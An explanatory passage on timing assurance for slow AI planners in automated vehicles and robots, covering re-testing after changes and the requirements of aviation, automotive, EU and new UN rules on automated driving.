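Slow models also need a longer record than fast ones. A May 2026 proposal for the UN rules on automated driving, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), sets a recording interval for camera images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. If a model takes six seconds per plan and starts the next one immediately, the plan in use can be based on an image almost 12 seconds old. An investigator of a collision would then not have that image. The robot should save each plan's source image along with the plan.

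Many changes make the old measurements unreliable:

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New model version, prompt or token cap | The agent's miss rate, and the monitor's response time while the model runs |
| New driver, operating system or compiler | All measured times and the schedulability calculation |
| New power mode, clock setting or cooling | All measured times |
| Another program on the same computer | Response times and memory traffic |
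| New network or model provider | Lost connections and late answers |
| New brakes, tyres, load or top speed | The deadline and the switching proof |

A new model doesn't change the switching proof, but it may slow the monitor beyond the bound assumed in the proof. The team should also test again if a logged monitor response takes longer than the calculated bound, because that means one of the assumptions was wrong.

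### What the rules require

Aviation has the most detailed rules on timing. According to Electronic Design, DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires evidence that timing guarantees hold, as do ISO 26262 for cars and IEC 61508 for industrial equipment. For multicore processors, A(M)C 20-193, guidance from the European and US aviation authorities, calls for evidence that developers understand how the cores interfere with one another and have bounded the worst-case execution time. In practice, designers therefore have to keep a language model that reasons at length out of any function that needs such a bound.

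The car and industrial standards give less detailed guidance on multicore timing. The fault-tolerant time interval in ISO 26262 can fail to cover a planner that is slow by design. A manufacturer that follows ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, still has to show the reviewer where its time bounds come from.

EU approval rules for driverless vehicles also cover hazards that arise without a fault. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), since amended, defines "operational safety" as freedom from unreasonable risks from such hazards. It also distinguishes operational functions such as emergency braking, which work over milliseconds, from tactical ones such as choosing a lane, which work over seconds. These definitions don't set deadlines, so a model that takes six seconds to choose a lane arguably fits the tactical category even if that is unsafe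 on a particular road.

A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that such a vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human, and that manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible test methods and continuous monitoring. It reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027. The later date matches a formal notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026), under which UN Regulation No. 185 takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

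The United States takes part through a parallel agreement. Each country in that agreement decides how much of the global text to adopt, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

The UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a co-chair of the group that drafted them, cited in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This gives manufacturers considerable freedom to choose their timing evidence, so a lot depends on how closely the assessor questions it.

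Work on large models has only begun. In an October 2026 paper, Japan proposes a way to address cars driven by a single AI model, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The summary lists concerns about opaque decisions, reproducibility and accident investigations, but not response time. The working group has until January 2029 to submit draft amendments.

Other proposals address deadlines directly. Four countries and the European Transport Safety Council want a car to start its fallback whenever too little time remains to hand control to the person inside. The United Kingdom has raised possible requirements for what a car must do when remote help doesn't arrive, which was the problem in the San Francisco blackout.

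A Dutch proposal to regulate AI through the manufacturer's internal processes could make timing harder to check. The proposal is partly meant to avoid a new approval for every model update, but an update can slow responses by lengthening the model's answers or increasing its memory traffic. The manufacturer's processes would therefore need to include a timing test for every update.

The UN regulation covers passenger and goods vehicles and some light vehicles, so it would not normally apply to a delivery robot on a pavement. The robot's maker would have to follow local rules and general product safety law, or could ask for the evidence voluntarily.
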